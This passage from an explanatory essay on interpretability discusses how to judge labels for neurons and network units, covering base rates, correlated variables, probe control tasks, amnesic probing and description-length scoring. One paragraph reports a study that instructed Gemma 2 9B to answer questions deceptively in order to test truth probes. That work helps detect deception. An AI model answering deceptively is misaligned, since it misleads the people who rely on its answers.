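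The high AUC doesn't justify the label "social security" either, because such phrases are even rarer in ordinary text than Monarch butterflies were in ImageNet. If a phrase occurs three times per million tokens, the minimum for this test, and a neuron fires on 90% of its occurrences and 1% of other tokens, only about one in 3,700 of the neuron's activations will be on the phrase. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that a probe can be accurate even if the neuron doesn't represent the concept.

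### Correlated variables

A researcher can also attribute too many features to a unit. If an animal usually runs when it is near a wall, a cell that responds only to walls will seem to respond to running as well.

Suppose a mouse is near a wall half the time and running half the time, and that 90% of the time it is doing both or neither. A cell fires exactly when the mouse is near a wall. Its activity carries 1 bit about walls and 0.53 bits about running, so it seems to respond to both. But once we know whether the mouse is near a wall, the cell's activity adds no information about running (the conditional mutual information is 0), so we should drop the "running" label.

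Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, applied this idea to recordings from the hippocampus of 16 mice freely exploring an arena with four objects. They used calcium imaging, which measures fluorescence that brightens when a cell fires, and tested each neuron against 17 behavioural variables. To rule out coincidences between slowly changing signals, they compared each result with versions in which they had shifted the behaviour in time. They also required at least 0.04 bits more information than chance, roughly a correlation of 0.23.

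Counting each neuron once per session, the researchers found that 25.8% were selective for at least one variable. Of these, 19.0% seemed selective for two or more. Correcting for correlated variables reduced the number of neurons with several selectivities from 1,480 to 868, so the researchers attribute 41.4% of the apparent mixed selectivity to correlations in behaviour.

Conditional mutual information did little of this work, however. The correction resolved each pair of variables by the first of four steps that applied:

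1. If one variable was part of another or nearly duplicated it, a fixed rule chose which to keep. For example, freezing took priority over rest, and running over speed.
2. If a neuron was selective for both position and a zone of the arena, the researchers merged the two when the neuron's preferred place lay in that zone. Otherwise they kept only position.
3. If the two variables were not significantly related, they kept both.
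4. For the remaining pairs, they used conditional mutual information.

Most of the reduction came from the first two steps. Only 260 pairs reached the fourth step, and both selectivities survived in 92.7% of them. Much of the 41.4% therefore reflects overlap in the list of variables. A cell that is active during both "freezing" and "rest" has one property with two names, and a shorter list would have prevented the problem. The rules also decide every case the same way, so a cell that really follows speed gets the label "running" if it passes the test for both.

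The fourth step was also lenient. When two variables carried overlapping information, the researchers dropped one only if it kept less than a tenth of its information after they took the other into account. As a check, they ran the same procedure on simulated neurons with a single true selectivity. It assigned two or more selectivities to 4.5% of these neurons, compared with 11.2% of the real selective neurons. Errors of this kind could therefore account for more than a third of the apparent mixing, but some of it is real.

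The method can miss information too. It applies the correction only to variables that each passed a test on their own, so it would never find the exclusive-or unit. It also excludes most cases in which a neuron is less active during a behaviour, although a drop in activity can also carry information. Pospelov and colleagues can control only for behaviour they measured. For instance, because the four objects stayed in fixed places, no analysis of these recordings can fully separate a response to an object from a response to its location.

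### Information that can be decoded

Mutual information measures everything a decoder could extract from a unit, however complicated the decoder. A probe is a more practical measure, but a powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which tag.

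| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags, but the large one could have mostly memorized them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit. Barez and colleagues note that when this difference is small, we can't tell what the probe's success depends on.

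*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The task therefore resembles language very little, and a probe can do well on it purely by memorizing each word's tag.

More recent controls target the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transferring an activation pattern from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transfers from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the transfer outcomes among patterns from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. Like conditional mutual information,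 this control tests what the activations reveal once we know the position.

### Information that the network uses

Even information that passes these checks may have no effect on the network's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing information from BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the commonest answer. Then they measured how well the model still predicted words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), which proposes more precise ways to remove a property, breaks the argument into four tests:

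1. The activations contain the information.
2. The model does worse without it.
3. The model does worse than it would after losing the same amount of random information.
4. Giving the information back restores most of the performance.

The table shows the first three for some of the properties that Elazar and colleagues studied.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest answer | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
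|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information made BERT's word predictions much worse, and giving it back restored them. Probes could also find phrase boundaries, but removing this information did no harm when the model could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little, or use them mainly in earlier layers.

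Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a similar gap for single neurons, which in their study were the 768 entries of a layer's output in a multilingual version of BERT. They used three methods to rank the neurons by relevance to grammatical properties such as tense and gender. Probes limited to a few neurons were most accurate when one of these methods chose the neurons. But another method, which ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, past and present tense, was usually better at finding neurons that change the model's output.

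To test this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the chosen neurons towards their average values for a different tense, number or gender. A shift succeeds if it changes only that property, for example by turning "makes" into "made" rather than "prepared". For Spanish gender, shifting 50 neurons in an early layer produced the intended kind of change in 37% of predictions, while setting the same number of neurons to zero produced it in 0%. They conclude that the neurons that carry information and those the model uses overlap but are not the same.

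In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively. They then listed the 100 sparse autoencoder latents most closely aligned with a probe for truth and the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 12 latents were on both lists, though that is well above the 0.6 expected by chance. Removing 16 latents that were on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 latents from the probe's list alone and 1% for random ones.

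This comparison is biased toward the shared latents, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The gap also shrank to 12% versus 9% when they chose the latents using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The small overlap between the lists is better evidence that decoding and use differ.

A failed intervention can also mislead. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction never changed the model's behaviour, but replacing the whole activation pattern with one from another input did. The model may use the information through directions that the probe did not find.

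### A label as a summary

The best defence of labels is that they are summaries. A complete account of a unit would be its weights, which are hard to interpret, so a label is meant to leave things out. On this view, a label should be judged by how well it predicts the unit's activations relative to its length.

We can make this exact by counting the bits needed to write down the label, plus the bits needed to give the activations to someone who has the label and the inputs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the same principle to evaluate probes. Suppose naming a feature and its weight takes 20 bits, and we want to describe the first unit, r = 2A + B, on 1,000 inputs.

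| Label | Bits for the label | Bits for the activations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| "A" | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| "A, plus B at half the weight" | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The short label is much better than no label, but the longer one is better. If *B* is present in only one input in 1,000, naming it would save about 11 bits but take 20, so "A" is the better label. Over 10,000 inputs, naming *B* would save about 114 bits, so the longer label would be better.

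By this standard, a one-word label can be the best description of a unit that carries more than one feature, and a detailed description like those of the macaque neurons is better only if it predicts enough extra activity to justify its length. But the standard weights every bit equally. If a unit responds to a rare but very important feature, a label that omits that feature could score well and still poorly predict the effect of removing the unit.

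The defence also requires that labels predict activations reasonably well, and many don't. The share of variance a label explains is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual activations, once the predictions are scaled and shifted to fit best. GPT-4's average correlation of 0.16 for neurons in GPT-2 XL corresponds to less than 3% of the variance. A correlation of 0.38, the average for descriptions of ResNet-50 neurons as weighted sums of concepts, corresponds to about 14%.

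### Measuring what a label explains

To measure a label's share fairly, a researcher would first draw a representative sample of inputs, including weak and zero responses. Someone who can't see the activations would then apply the label to each input. The researcher would use one part of the sample to learn the average activation for each value of the label, and the other part to test these predictions:

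share of variance = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors / variance of the activations)

share of information = I(label; r) / H(r)

The second formula works only if activations are sorted into ranges or rounded to a stated precision. When noise makes identical inputs produce different activations, the denominator should be I(input; r), which leaves out the noise.

The choice of measure matters a lot for the invented train neuron, whose top 100 photographs nearly all showed trains. The label "train" is a poor description of the neuron's activations. It explains about 9% of their variance, if we treat each activation as the midpoint of its range, and accounts for only 0.03 of the 1.53 bits of entropy across the six ranges, or about 2%. But the neuron is a moderately useful clue to whether a photograph shows a train. Because trains are rare, there are only 0.11 bits of uncertainty about that,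 and the neuron's activation removes 29% of it.

Even a perfect label for a biological neuron would not predict how the neuron's response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. Suppose a cell's responses have a variance of 10, of which 4 is this noise, and a label explains another 3. The label explains 30% of the total variance, but half of the 6 that any label could explain. Experimenters can estimate the noise by repeating stimuli.

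When a label captures only a small share of a unit's information, conditional mutual information can help find what is missing. For the first unit, I(B; r | A) is 1 bit, so *B* accounts for everything the label "A" leaves out. For the exclusive-or unit it is also 1 bit, although *B* seemed irrelevant on its own. A researcher would therefore have to run this test on variables that failed the first screen as well as those that passed, and confirm any addition to the label on new inputs.
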